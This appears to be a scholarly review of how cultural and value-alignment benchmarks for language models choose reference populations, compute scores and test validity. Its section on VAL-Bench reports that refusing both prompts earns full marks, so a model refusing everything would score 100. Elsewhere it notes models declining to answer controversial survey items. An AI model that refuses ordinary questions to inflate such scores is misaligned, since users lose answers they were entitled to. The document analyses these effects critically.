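Here $x$ is a person's answer, $\eta$ is the underlying attitude, $\lambda$ is the question's loading, $\tau$ is the answer expected from someone whose attitude is at zero, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Configural invariance means the same questions group together in every country. Metric invariance adds that $\lambda$ is the same everywhere, so a given difference in attitude changes the answer by the same amount. Scalar invariance adds that $\tau$ is the same, so people with the same attitude give the same answer on average. Comparing national averages requires all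 three. If Italians agree with survey statements slightly more readily than Germans whatever the subject, $\tau$ will differ, and the two countries will have different averages even if their attitudes are identical.

Scalar invariance is hard to find. Schwartz's questions, in the 21-item form used by the European Social Survey, are among the better tested, but *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that studies of them could separate only seven values, which reached metric but not scalar invariance. Alemán and Woods found in 2016 that the World Values Survey's value orientations lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies.

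In *Clusters of cultures*, Van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen (2016) studied how answers about family and gender roles go together across Europe, and found four groups of countries where respondents understand the questions differently, most clearly those on gender roles. A researcher would naturally score agreement that a job makes a woman independent as egalitarian, and agreement that most women really want a home and children as the opposite. Where respondents see no conflict between the two statements, the combined score doesn't correspond to any view they hold. Van Vlimmeren and colleagues conclude that the same answer might be egalitarian in one country and the reverse in another.

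Inglehart and his co-author Christian Welzel reject the requirement. They argue that a country-level index can be meaningful even if individuals' answers to its questions do not correlate, provided that it predicts things outside the survey. Their own index of "emancipative values", which covers matters such as personal autonomy and gender equality, tracks countries' levels of democracy. Van Vlimmeren and colleagues accept this argument for an index that combines different components. Income, education and occupation, for example, can make a sensible index of social status however they correlate. But they do not accept the argument for several questions that are all supposed to measure the same component.

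Welzel and Inglehart may well be right for political science, but their defence is less useful for a benchmark, because a language model has no political system for its score to predict. If a model's answer matches the average in both Sweden and Bulgaria, the designer needs to know that the answer means the same thing in both countries. A correlation between countries' averages and their political systems doesn't establish that.

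### Annotators, constitutions and official lists

Surveys rarely cover concrete situations, such as whether a guest may refuse food. Many designers therefore pay annotators to judge short scenarios and treat the majority's answer as correct. This is cheap and flexible, but it may treat a handful of people's judgments as those of a whole population. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SeaExam, a benchmark that puts Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand under one label. Taking the majority answer also removes the minority's view from the standard, even if the vote was close.

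Another option is a written constitution, a short list of principles for how a model should behave, which the public can read and argue with. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) proposes six tests for any set of values used to train a model, and the tests also suit benchmarks. The people affected should endorse the values, outsiders should find it hard to manipulate them, and people should be able to inspect them. The values should also give specific guidance, apply to new situations and get wiser as more people take part. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman consider constitutions weakest on specific guidance. When one project let members of the public propose and vote on principles, the resulting list said that an AI should be fun and that it should always do the right thing. Two graders could both accept the second principle and still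 disagree about every answer they mark.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried interviews instead. A chatbot asked 500 Americans what an AI should attend to when answering three divisive requests, one of them from a Christian girl considering an abortion. Participants then judged which of two considerations was wiser in that situation. The top-ranked values included some from women who had themselves sought advice about abortion, although nobody had named them as experts. About 89% of participants thought the outcome was fair, even if their own value did not come first. The figure is impressive for such a subject, but it measures approval of a procedure, on three questions in one country.

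Researchers or officials can also draw up a list of values and write questions to cover it. Yang, Leng and colleagues (2026) did this for China in *ABench*, using "published official frameworks" and sociological literature. They divided three dimensions into 16 core values, and those into 158 derived values.

| Dimension | Core values | Derived values | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Order | Human rights, freedom, democracy, equality, integrity, rule of law, justice | 96 | 1,799 |
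| Survival Guarantee | Security, peace, health, environmental protection | 32 | 618 |
| Civilization Progress | Development, civility, benevolence, dedication, harmony | 30 | 478 |

Ten graduate students in political theory wrote the 2,895 questions. Each question gives the model a role and is designed to lead it into a bad position. Each also has a reference answer that takes a firm stance, which a second AI model turned into a marking scheme. Working down a list has an advantage over borrowing a survey, because the designers can see which subjects they have missed, but they did not ask a sample of the Chinese public for its views.

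Most of the words in the table would suit a list of values almost anywhere, and the disagreements appear only in how answers are scored. In one question, an environmental group proposes that several countries jointly manage a marine reserve around some remote islands, and the model must explain the benefits as the responsible official. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so and scored zero because the designers regard the proposal as a threat to territorial sovereignty, though plenty of people would call its answer good. Another question asks a police captain to defend security checks on voters in border counties. Refusing is scored as correct because the checks would violate the constitutional right to vote, and many liberal democrats would agree.

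Although 13 of the 16 models were Chinese, Claude Haiku 4.5, an American model, came first with 86.26 out of 100, and the runner-up scored 56.08. The ranking probably reflects resistance to leading questions at least as much as closeness to Chinese culture. Yang and colleagues describe their list as a regional standard that reflects local regulations and cultural expectations, and they do not claim that it is universal.

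### Asking a nation and asking a community

A designer can also start from the issues a particular public is arguing about. In *KorNAT*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) objected that questions from global surveys miss what matters in a particular country. They collected 1,644 keywords from a year of South Korean news and from reports on social conflict, had a language model draft questions from news articles, and paid people to revise the drafts twice. They then surveyed 6,174 Koreans on 4,000 questions about social values, and each question received an average of 219 answers. People aged 60 and over made up 11.47% of the respondents but 19.96% of the population, so weighting by age alone would count each of their answers about 1.7 times.

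Lee and colleagues used the full spread of Koreans' answers as the standard, so a model's score on each question is the share of respondents who chose the same option. Because Koreans disagree, even a model that always picked the most popular answer would score only 0.450 out of 1. This maximum is worth publishing because it shows readers how much agreement there was to match. The benchmark also has 6,000 common-knowledge questions taken from Korean school textbooks and exam guides. An organisation that reviews datasets for the government approved the benchmark's quality, but that does not mean the state endorsed the answers.

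In *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inference Quality Benchmark for Community Values*, Johnson, Reddick and Smith (2025) plan to copy this method in the United States but reject its national standard. They argue that an American average would hide the views of Black Americans, and that "AI safety" already tends to mean the majority's norms. Their benchmark, CIVIQ, would take its topics from Black media outlets and from long-running disputes such as reparations and Confederate monuments. Black historians and educators would help choose what counts as common knowledge, because textbooks leave much of it out. The pass mark would be 0.70, taken from Black history exams at historically Black colleges, rather than the 0.60 that KorNAT takes from a Korean school-equivalency exam.

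Johnson and colleagues also want the community to control how its answers are used. Anyone using the full dataset would have to sign an agreement not to use it for predictive policing, tenant screening or similar purposes. National surveys rarely offer respondents similar protection, and a group with reason to fear surveillance may not take part without it.

CIVIQ is a plan without results so far, and it would still have the problem of averages, but within one community. The designers intend to sample descendants of enslaved Americans, Caribbean and African immigrants, several faiths and people who have been in prison, and these groups will disagree with one another too. A community standard also needs outside checks as much as a national one does, because its creators can have conflicts of interest. In this case, ChatBlackGPT, a chatbot built for Black users, would help write the knowledge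 questions and is an obvious candidate for testing, and one of the three authors works for it.

### How far a country stands for a culture

Most cultural benchmarks group people by country because surveys do. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) tests how much this leaves out. The researchers, from Ghent University, put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and took each model's most common answer. They dropped eight questions that at least one model would not answer, most of them about controversial topics or particular institutions. They then scored how closely the answers of each of the survey's 50,116 respondents, from 29 European countries and Israel, matched each model's.

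Country of residence alone explained 7.3% of the variation in these individual scores for Mistral Large, 27.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, and between 15% and 22% for the other eight models. Fifteen personal characteristics, including education, income, religion and age, explained about as much as country or less. Country and characteristics together explained at most 42.8%, so for every model more than half of the variation was between people whom these categories don't distinguish.

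People in Sweden were closest to the models on average, and people in Bulgaria were furthest away. The gap between the two countries was wider than the gap between any two groups within a single personal characteristic, such as age or income. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's sample to have the same mix of ages, incomes and so on, the differences between countries barely shrank. But a national score does not show a pattern that ran across the whole survey. The models were closer to people who were richer, better educated and less religious, and Muslims were further from them than any other group. A developer could therefore bring a model closer to a country's average without bringing it any closer to the country's poor.

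The result depended on the questions. Country explained much less for most of the models on Schwartz's 21 questions, which describe a person in general terms and ask respondents how similar they are to that person. The full set includes questions on gay adoption, climate change and European unification, where a country's politics and media probably shape the answers. Scholars have long argued over whether values vary mainly between nations or within them, and Wightman and colleagues think their findings support both sides. Their evidence covers only Europe and Israel, with prompts in English, but a designer elsewhere can repeat the check on any survey that records who the respondents are.

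AlKhamissi and colleagues object more broadly to how cultural benchmarks are built. They reviewed 20 and found six recurring faults: drawing on Western, urban internet users, treating nations as cultures, letting a few annotators speak for a group, reducing moral judgment to rating scales, assuming consensus, and removing context from situations. Anthropologists mostly think of culture as something people do and argue over in particular settings, so a benchmark ought to record disagreement too. AlKhamissi and colleagues want social scientists to help lead every stage of the work, and communities to say which of their disputes matter. They would still include the nation as one layer of culture among several.

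Some benchmark designers deliberately choose topics on which cultures differ. The checklist in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) rejects any topic that does not reveal cultural differences. This makes sense for a test meant to distinguish cultures, but it excludes whatever people everywhere agree on, so the cultures will look more different than they are.

The anthropologists diagnose the problem persuasively, but their advice is harder to follow. Watching how a model negotiates competing norms in an open-ended conversation would reveal more than a rating from 1 to 10, but two observers might describe the same conversation differently, and comparing 20 models that way would be slow. A designer who needs a numerical score can still adopt several of the easier suggestions, such as reporting results for groups within a country and marking the questions on which people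 there disagree.

### A standard with a date on it

Public opinion keeps changing after a survey ends. The Indonesian answers on abortion quoted earlier date from 2018 and the Dutch ones from 2022, yet a benchmark built on both treats them as one fixed target. Analyses summarised in *Cultures and Persons* found that emancipative values rose over time in almost every nation sampled, fastest in knowledge economies and slowest in traditional ones. A fixed standard therefore goes out of date faster in some countries than in others, and a model that matches current Dutch opinion could lose points for it.

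The questions also go out of date. Lee and colleagues took their keywords from news published between August 2022 and July 2023, which made KorNAT topical, but it covers no dispute that began later. They say it needs regular updates. New questions make scores hard to compare from year to year, though, and even unchanged questions can shift in meaning. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, note that studies testing for invariance across both years and countries have often failed to find it. A sensible compromise is to keep a core of old questions, replace the rest on a schedule, and print the survey year beside the score.

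### Why designers state a standard anyway

Designers have a good reply to much of this criticism. A model's answers favour some values over others whether or not anyone has written down a standard. Klingefjord and colleagues describe the usual alternative, in which a few paid contractors compare responses under instructions from even fewer company employees. Outsiders can't easily tell what those people preferred or why, whereas anyone can look up ABench's treatment of remote islands and object to it. Lee and colleagues say they surveyed thousands of Koreans so that a few AI researchers would not assign the answers arbitrarily. Wallach and colleagues argue that measuring any abstract concept means including some of its meanings and leaving out others, so leaving it undefined only makes those choices harder to find.

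The reply justifies having an explicit standard, but not any particular one. A published definition can still come from people with no authority to speak for the group it names, and a ministry or company may adopt it because it is the only one available. The strength of the reply also depends on how much the designers disclose. Outsiders can contest a standard if the designers publish the definition, the questions and reference answers, who supplied them and when, and how much those people disagreed. If they publish only a league table headed "cultural alignment", the standard is nearly as hidden as the contractors' preferences were.

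## Calculating the score and seeing what it discards

After designers decide whose answers count, they still have to turn a model's output into a number. Most follow the same six steps: get an answer from the model, code it as one of the permitted options, compare it with the standard, average over questions, average over groups of people, and rank the models. Every step loses information, and at almost any step, a different but equally reasonable choice can change which model ranks first.

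### Getting an answer and coding it

The simplest method is to ask once and record the reply, but a model may answer differently the next time. Many researchers therefore ask repeatedly and count the answers. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* uses 100 replies for each distribution, and Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) collected 500 per question for *Beyond Marginal Distributions*. Researchers with access to a model's internal probabilities can instead read off how likely the model is to give each option.

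Some studies keep only the most common reply, which discards how often the model answers differently. A model that answers "yes" 55% of the time then gets the same code as one that always answers "yes", although users of the first would get "no" almost half the time.

Coding can also reduce the number of answers a question allows. Johnson, whose thesis *Measuring the Machine* contains a benchmark described below, found that Google's 2022 models could not spread probability sensibly over ten options. Johnson therefore reduced the survey's ten-point abortion scale to "justifiable" and "not justifiable" for both people and models. This puts a respondent who chose 10 in the same category as one who chose a number just above the cutoff. Replies such as "it depends on the circumstances" fit no option. Williams and colleagues count a reply they can't match to an option as invalid, much as a survey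 records a non-response.

### Measuring the gap

Suppose people use a five-point scale, from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 5 ("strongly support"), to say whether the law should allow abortion at the patient's request. Half the population answers 1 and the other half answers 5. Let $h_i$ be the share of people who chose option $i$ and $m_i$ be the share of the model's answers that chose option $i$.

The simplest comparison is the difference between the two means:

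$$\left|\sum_i i\,m_i - \sum_i i\,h_i\right|.$$

Total variation distance adds up the gaps option by option and halves the sum, so that it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap):

$$TV = \tfrac12\sum_i |m_i - h_i|.$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence comes from information theory. It measures how inefficient it would be to describe the people's answers using the model's distribution:

$$KL(h\,\|\,m) = \sum_i h_i \log_2\frac{h_i}{m_i}.$$

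Jensen–Shannon distance compares both distributions with their midpoint, $a = (h+m)/2$:

$$JS = \sqrt{\tfrac12 KL(h\,\|\,a) + \tfrac12 KL(m\,\|\,a)}.$$

The table applies these formulas to four imaginary models. It also gives the Wasserstein distance, described earlier, in steps along the scale.

| Model's answers | Mean difference | Total variation | Jensen–Shannon | KL (bits) | Wasserstein (steps) |
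|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | infinite | 2 |
| Always 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.56 | infinite | 2 |
| Each option equally often | 0 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 1.32 | 0.8 |
| Half 1, half 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that always answers 3 matches the population's mean exactly, but nobody in the population gave that answer, so its total variation distance is 1, the worst possible. Only the model that reproduces the split gets 0 in every column. By total variation, a model that always takes one side's position is closer to the population than one that spreads its answers evenly, because it matches half the population's answers. Wasserstein distance reverses that order. It also gives "always 1" and "always 3" the same score, since any constant answer is an average of two steps from the answers in this population.

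None of these distances is the correct one, but some suit a question better than others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* uses Wasserstein distance because its answer scale has an order, and *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) notes that total variation ignores how far apart two options are. Unordered options, such as a list of possible national goals, have no steps between them to count, so *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) uses Jensen–Shannon distance for unordered answers and Wasserstein for ordered ones. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) averages the two with equal weight, which is convenient but gives a number with no clear meaning. Some researchers report the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can be mistaken for the distance but omits the square root, so "always 1" would get 0.31 instead of 0.56.

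Johnson prefers KL divergence because it penalizes a model for neglecting minority answers. In one of Johnson's examples, 12% of French respondents thought abortion always justifiable, while Google's PaLM-540B gave that answer a probability of 0.5%. The neglected answer adds less than 0.06 to the total variation distance but 0.55 bits to the KL divergence. If the model's probability were 0.05%, the KL figure would rise to 0.95 bits, although hardly any user would notice the difference between one reply in 200 and one in 2,000. If the probability were zero, the KL divergence would be infinite. A researcher who samples 100 replies and never sees one of the options must therefore add a small made-up probability to it, and the size of that addition can determine the score.

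### Whether anyone wants the split

A model with a perfect score in the table expresses strong opposition to abortion on request to half its users and strong support for it to the other half. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to sampling from a population's opinions in this way because the model gives one position with full confidence in each conversation and leaves out the rest, which hides the disagreement the method is supposed to represent.

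Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, separate three aims that researchers often treat as one. A model can match how common each view is (distributional pluralism), follow a stated perspective when a user asks for one (steerable pluralism), or set out the range of views people hold (Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of publicly acceptable opinion). For someone who wants to think through abortion, an answer that explains both sides is probably the most useful. A five-point item has no option for such an answer, so the researcher would have to code it as a 3, which gives a total variation distance of 1, or as a refusal.

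Matching the split makes more sense when the user is a researcher. A pollster simulating a survey wants the right proportions, and so might a regulator worried that a model used by millions is pushing everyone toward one opinion. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 29 papers that state both an aim and a human reference group. The papers contain 38 combinations of the two, of which 18 were about matching proportions and four were about covering the range of views. Published scores are therefore more useful to pollsters than to people who want advice.

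### Averaging over questions

The usual next step is to average the distances over all the questions in a set $Q$:

$$D = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} d(m_q, h_q).$$

This treats each question separately. Suppose half of a population supports policy A, half supports policy B, and nobody supports both. A model that flips a coin for each policy has a distance of 0 on both questions, but half of its simulated people support both policies or neither, which no real person does.

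Williams and colleagues looked for this fault using 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They compared two ways of making a small model, phi-3, answer like a group: describing the group in the prompt, and using OpinionGPT, a set of versions trained on what members of each group had written on Reddit. OpinionGPT came closer to the human answers on single questions, but prompting was slightly better at reproducing which answers go together, and neither came close to the human pattern. They calculated the correlations from ten group averages, not from individual people's answers, so the small difference between the methods is weak evidence that prompting is better. The evidence that both methods fail is stronger, and an average of single-question distances would not have shown that failure.

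An average also needs weights. Imagine that model X scores 90 for frankness and 50 for tact, while model Y scores 60 and 75. With equal weights, X leads:

$$X = 0.5(90)+0.5(50)=70, \qquad Y = 0.5(60)+0.5(75)=67.5.$$

With a weight of 0.4 on frankness and 0.6 on tact, Y leads:

$$X = 0.4(90)+0.6(50)=66, \qquad Y = 0.4(60)+0.6(75)=69.$$

The two models swap places when the weight on frankness crosses $5/11$, or about 0.45, although neither model has changed. Few people could justify a weight of 0.5 over 0.45. Adding the scores is also a choice. Multiplying each model's two scores instead, which penalises a model for being weak on either value, gives 4,500 for both.

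Designers who never discuss weights still set them by how many questions they write for each category. A plain average over all the questions in ABench, the Chinese benchmark described earlier, would give social order 62% of the weight and civilisational progress 17%.

### Averaging over groups

A population's answers are themselves an average. If the groups $g$ don't overlap and together include everyone, the share of people giving answer $y$ is

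$$P(y)=\sum_g w_g\,P(y\mid g),$$

where $w_g$ is the group's share of the population. Wu and Bodhwani show with an invented example how much this can hide. Two groups are equally large, and option A has the support of 80% of the first and 20% of the second. A model asked to answer for each group has them the wrong way round. Overall, both the people and the model are at 50%, so the total variation distance is 0, but within each group it is 0.6. A designer who pools the answers first reports a perfect match. One who scores each group first and then averages reports 0.6.

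The second designer still has to weight the groups. If a model's distance is 0.1 for a majority of 90% and 0.5 for a minority of 10%, weighting by population gives 0.14 and weighting the groups equally gives 0.30. Population weighting suits someone who wants to know how the model treats the average person, while equal weighting suits someone worried about neglected groups. The same choice arises with countries, where equal weighting gives a person in a small country far more influence than a person in a large one.

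Reporting every group separately avoids having to weight them, but some groups are small. Some combinations of characteristics have only 15 survey respondents, while others have 350. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* therefore redraws each sample 1,000 times and reports how much the distance varies. The resulting interval shows how uncertain the estimate is for a group of 15, which a single average would hide.

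Ranking, the last step, discards the size of the gaps between scores, so X's 2.5-point lead over Y looks the same as a 40-point lead would.

### Four things that benchmarks call alignment

All of this assumes that alignment means closeness to a population's answers. Four recent benchmarks show how much the word can vary.

Johnson's World Values Benchmark relies on survey answers but takes more care than most benchmarks in getting them from the model. Johnson wrote between 6 and 20 paraphrases of each survey question, because small changes of wording altered the models' answers. For each paraphrase, the model's internal scores give a probability for every option, and Johnson averages these over the paraphrases. Johnson then corrects for the models' bias toward certain phrases, especially "very important", by measuring how probable each phrase is without a real question, dividing by that figure,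 and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. This can change the results drastically. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% on a yes-or-no question, but 75% without a real question, the corrected probability is 33%.

Johnson then compares the corrected distribution with each country's, using KL divergence and the sum of absolute differences, which is twice the total variation distance. On belief in hell, abortion, and freedom versus security, the two PaLM models of 2022 came closest to the United States. When Johnson combined ten questions into a position on the Inglehart–Welzel map, the models landed near Spain and Luxembourg. Johnson attributes this to the mixed American profile, which is traditional about religion and authority but liberal about rights. The map alone doesn't show that the models' answers on abortion and hell were closest to American ones.

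The processing also changes the score considerably. The smaller model's position on the traditional–secular axis was 0.29 with single prompts, 0.59 with paraphrases and 0.78 after the correction. Johnson says the aim is to find associations beneath the model's verbal habits, not to record how it behaves with users. But the thesis describes the correction in one passage as only dividing out the model's preference for a phrase, and in another as also substituting the survey respondents' preference, which would pull the model's position toward those of the people it is supposed to be compared with. The benchmark also leaves out languages other than English, differences within countries, and anything a model writes at length.

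*Distributional Open-Ended Evaluation of LLM Cultural Value Alignment Based on Value Codebook* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2026) introduces DOVE, which compares models' free writing with 15,213 essays, blogs and similar texts by people in South Korea, Japan, China and the United States. The models write about the same 824 topics as the people, such as what makes a good romantic partner. A language model then picks out the values each text expresses and matches them to a codebook of labels such as "filial devotion". The researchers built the codebook by trial and error. A second model tried to reconstruct each text from its labels alone, and the procedure split labels that covered too much and merged those that few texts used. The matched labels give one distribution of values for the human texts and another for each model's texts. DOVE compares the two using a relative of Wasserstein distance,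 which gives less weight to mismatches between similar values.

Lee, Yi and colleagues tested whether twelve models' DOVE scores predicted how well the models detected content that is harmful in a given culture. The average correlation was 0.32, compared with 0.16 for scores from World Values Survey questions. Using a simpler distance measure reduced DOVE's correlation to 0.13, so the choice of formula mattered about as much as the choice between essays and questionnaires. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, and a model can detect offensive posts without sharing a culture's values. People who publish essays online are also not a random sample of their country, which is the main disadvantage of using essays instead of surveys.

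Gupta, O'Shea and Barez (2025), in *VAL-Bench*, dispense with a reference population. They took 114,745 controversies from Wikipedia and wrote two prompts for each, one asking the model to explain why it believes one side and the other asking the same for the opposite side. One pair concerns whether sweatshops harm garment workers or help poor countries develop. A judge model rates how far the two replies agree, from −2 to 2. If the model refuses one prompt, the pair gets 0, and if it refuses both, the pair gets the full 2. With $\bar s$ as the average rating, the score is

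$$25(\bar s + 2),$$

which runs from 0 to 100. Claude Haiku 3.5 came first with 68.8, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 4 with 68.3, while GPT-4o scored 24.6.

Haiku 3.5 refused both prompts in 15.1% of pairs, and Sonnet 4 in 2.4%. Leaving those pairs out gives Haiku 63.2 and Sonnet 67.6, which reverses their order. A model that refused everything would score 100, as would one that defended sweatshops every time. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a model can score well while favouring values that many people find undesirable. They treat consistency as a virtue that people can check without agreeing on which values are right. Consistency is reasonable to want from a model that gives advice, but a student preparing both sides of a debate would be best served by a model with a low score.

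Consistency can also conflict with matching a population. The model in the earlier table that answered 1 half the time and 5 half the time had a distance of 0, but it would contradict itself about half the time if asked about the same issue twice.

For EigenBench, Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, had models judge one another. Two models respond to an everyday question from the internet forum Reddit. A third, which doesn't know who wrote which response, decides which one better fits a written constitution, for example one about kindness. From about 30,000 such comparisons the researchers estimate $T_{ij}$, the share of its trust that judge $i$ places in model $j$. The final scores $t$ solve

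$$t_j=\sum_i t_i\,T_{ij},$$

so a judge's opinion counts for more if the judge itself scores well. Suppose there are only two models, and A places 60% of its trust in its own responses while B places 70% in its own. Giving the judges equal votes, A gets 45%. The formula gives A 43%, because B's higher score makes B's opinion count for more.

In a comparison of five models on kindness, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first and Claude 4 Sonnet second. Chang and colleagues also asked people to judge responses, and found that people's judgments differed from the models' about as much as from one another's. In another test, 15 models judged one another's answers to graduate-level science questions without an answer key, and the resulting ranking was close to the true one, with a rank correlation of 0.77. This is weak evidence about contested values, because models that are good at physics tend to converge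 on the same answer because it is correct, while any agreement about what kindness means may simply result from developers training their models in similar ways.

The weighting also assumes that a model that follows a constitution is a good judge of whether others do. Chang and colleagues themselves doubt that this holds for every trait, since a plain-spoken model may be no better than others at recognising plain speaking. The score also depends on the model's instructions. When they gave five models different personas, such as a Taoist or a corporate assistant, the persona accounted for 79% of the variation in scores and the underlying model for 21%. EigenBench leaves out any group of people whose agreement sets the standard, apart from whoever wrote the constitution.

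### The argument that some values have no common measure

The problem with weights so far has been that nobody knows the right ones, but a more radical view holds that no right ones exist. The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that basic human values such as liberty, equality and mercy conflict, and that no common measure ranks them. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies this argument to AI. A formula that gives every outcome a number ranks all outcomes in a single order. If Berlin is right, human values supply no such order, so whoever writes the formula has invented it. Better data would not help, because there would be no correct weights to find.

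*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) sets out a standard test for such cases, using an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Suppose the student finds neither option better. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better choice. But he would probably be just as torn if he learned that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought. So neither option is better, but they aren't equal either, and philosophers call such options incommensurable.

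The same test works on the models from the earlier example. With a weight of $5/11$ on frankness, X and Y both score 68.2. If X's frankness rises from 90 to 91, the formula ranks X higher. But a person who couldn't choose between a frank model and a tactful one would hardly be persuaded by one more point. The formula can represent a tie, but not indecision that persists after a small improvement.

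Philosophers disagree about how to explain the hesitation. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out several positions that Ruth Chang distinguishes. One is that a full ranking exists and people just don't know it. Another is that the relations between values are inherently fuzzy, and a third is that the values can't be compared at all. Chang herself thinks such options are "on a par", meaning that people can compare them and may care a great deal which they choose, but neither is better and they are not equal. Someone facing options on a par can still choose for a reason, by committing to what one of them offers. A later paper with the same title (2021) extends the idea from one person to groups with a stake in an AI system, who would have to deliberate together.

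If a full ranking exists but is unknown, a weighted score is a guess that could be right. Wang regards the view that such a ranking exists as a minority position. Wang also points out that incommensurability is a relation between options, so two options can involve very different values and still be easy to rank. Preventing the Holocaust clearly matters more than a piece of cake, even without an exchange rate between the values involved. Similarly, a model that beats another on both frankness and tact scores higher under any positive weights. This limits the argument against scores to comparisons in which each model is better at something, though at the top of a leaderboard that may be most of them.

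### The reply that every system makes trade-offs anyway

A model can't avoid ranking its values when it responds to a user. If a user asks whether their dead father's novel was any good, the model will be frank, tactful or some mixture of the two, and even a refusal favours one value over another. Wang describes the planning software of a self-driving car, which picks a path many times a second by adding up weighted scores for safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights by testing, and nobody claims that the weights reflect a defensible view of how to share out risk. Wang accepts that handing every hard choice to the driver would be dangerous. Spizzirri notes that methods that keep several goals separate only postpone the weighting, because the system must eventually choose one action.

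Spizzirri takes this as a sign of how deep the problem goes, but it also means that the earlier case for explicit standards applies to weights. Publishing the weights in advance also stops a benchmark's publisher from adjusting them once the results are in.

This is a good reason to state trade-offs openly, but it doesn't show that a leaderboard needs a single scale. A model can make a choice in each case without using one rate of exchange for all of them. It has to decide how to talk about the father's novel, but frankness need not have the same weight there as when a user asks about a lump in their breast. Publishing a leaderboard also doesn't require choosing between models, and nobody is harmed if X and Y are left unranked. A ministry that can buy only one model does have to choose, but it can set the weights for its own purpose, giving more weight to tact for a tutor of anxious teenagers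 and more to frankness for a tool that checks contracts. On Ruth Chang's account, the ministry would be committing itself to those weights, not discovering the true ones. The need to choose therefore justifies the ministry's weights better than the publisher's.

Using one scale across cases is easier to defend when many similar cases draw on the same budget. If a health service spends ten times as much to save a life in one department as in another, it could save more lives by moving money from the first to the second. Chatbot conversations don't compete in this way, because being frank with one user doesn't limit how tactful the chatbot can be with another.

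Even when a resource is scarce, researchers can compare ways to allocate it without choosing one. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how to allocate donated livers in the United States. Each rule they simulated ranks patients automatically, for instance by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. But they compared hundreds of versions of these rules on three separate measures: deaths, regional fairness and transport distance. They ruled out any version that another beat on every measure, and left policymakers to choose among the rest.

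A value benchmark could do something similar. Wang suggests that an AI agent could apply several acceptable weightings at once and treat a choice as hard whenever they disagree. Wang has not tested this concept, but the arithmetic is simple to apply to a leaderboard. Suppose reasonable people would give frankness a weight anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. X and Y have no fixed order in that range because the lead changes at 0.45, and this would still be true if X scored one point higher. A third model, Z, with 95 for frankness and 55 for tact, beats both throughout the range. The publisher can report that Z comes first and that the order of X and Y depends on what the buyer needs.

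Somebody still has to decide which weightings are acceptable, and a publisher could narrow the range until a favoured model wins. A wide range is harder to manipulate but leaves more models unranked. With no limits on the weights, Z would still rank above X because Z scores higher on both values, but Y would have no fixed place relative to either.

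## Testing whether the score is stable and valid

A score can have a published formula and sensible weights and still fail to measure a model's values. It may be mostly noise, changing whenever someone reorders the answers or rephrases a question. It may be stable but reflect something else, such as a tendency to agree with any statement in the prompt. Or it may fairly measure the model's answers to the benchmark's questions, but people then apply it to subjects and settings the benchmark never included. Each problem produces different evidence and needs a different test.

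| Fault | How it shows | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The score moves when the wording or layout changes but the meaning doesn't | Repeat the benchmark in several formats and compare the spread with the gaps between models |
| A stable measure of the wrong thing | The score repeats well but doesn't match the model's behaviour, or the model agrees with opposite statements | Compare answers with choices in realistic tasks, and include questions worded in the opposite direction |
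| A valid measure stretched too far | The score predicts answers to similar questions but not to others | Hold back some questions, topics and settings, and try to predict them |

All three tests also need figures for people, because people contradict themselves too.

Psychologists call agreement between repeated measurements reliability, and treat it as necessary for validity but not sufficient. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) describes a test in which a language model annotated submissions to consultations five times. The runs agreed almost perfectly, with coefficients of 0.994 to 0.996, but the paper warns that a model trained on general web text may not share the conventions of such documents. It could misread them the same way every time. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles from leading machine learning and language-processing conferences and offers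 benchmark designers a checklist for construct validity. It warns that weak links between a benchmark's tasks and what it is meant to measure can misdirect research and policy.

### Rewording the question

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) is the best-known stability test of cultural alignment. It tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large on 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had already answered. One question asks how important religion is in the respondent's life, with four options from "very important" to "not at all important". The study reversed the order of the options and, separately, had the models reply with either an option's number or its text.

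To judge the size of the resulting shifts, they put the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard deviation between countries on this scale was 0.114. Neighbouring options are a third of the scale apart, so a model that moved one option in the same direction on 62 of the 180 questions would shift by about 0.114 on average. Changing the order or format often moved the models by more than this. A benchmark that uses only one format could therefore place a model closer to one country than another because of the layout.

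Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025), in *Break the Checkbox*, also found that reordering the choices led to inconsistent answers, this time on the World Values Survey and Hofstede's dimensions. Models came closer to the human answers when they didn't have to pick an option. Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate cultural alignment as well as add noise to the measurement. However, someone has to code open answers, and the coder can introduce errors that a multiple-choice format would avoid.

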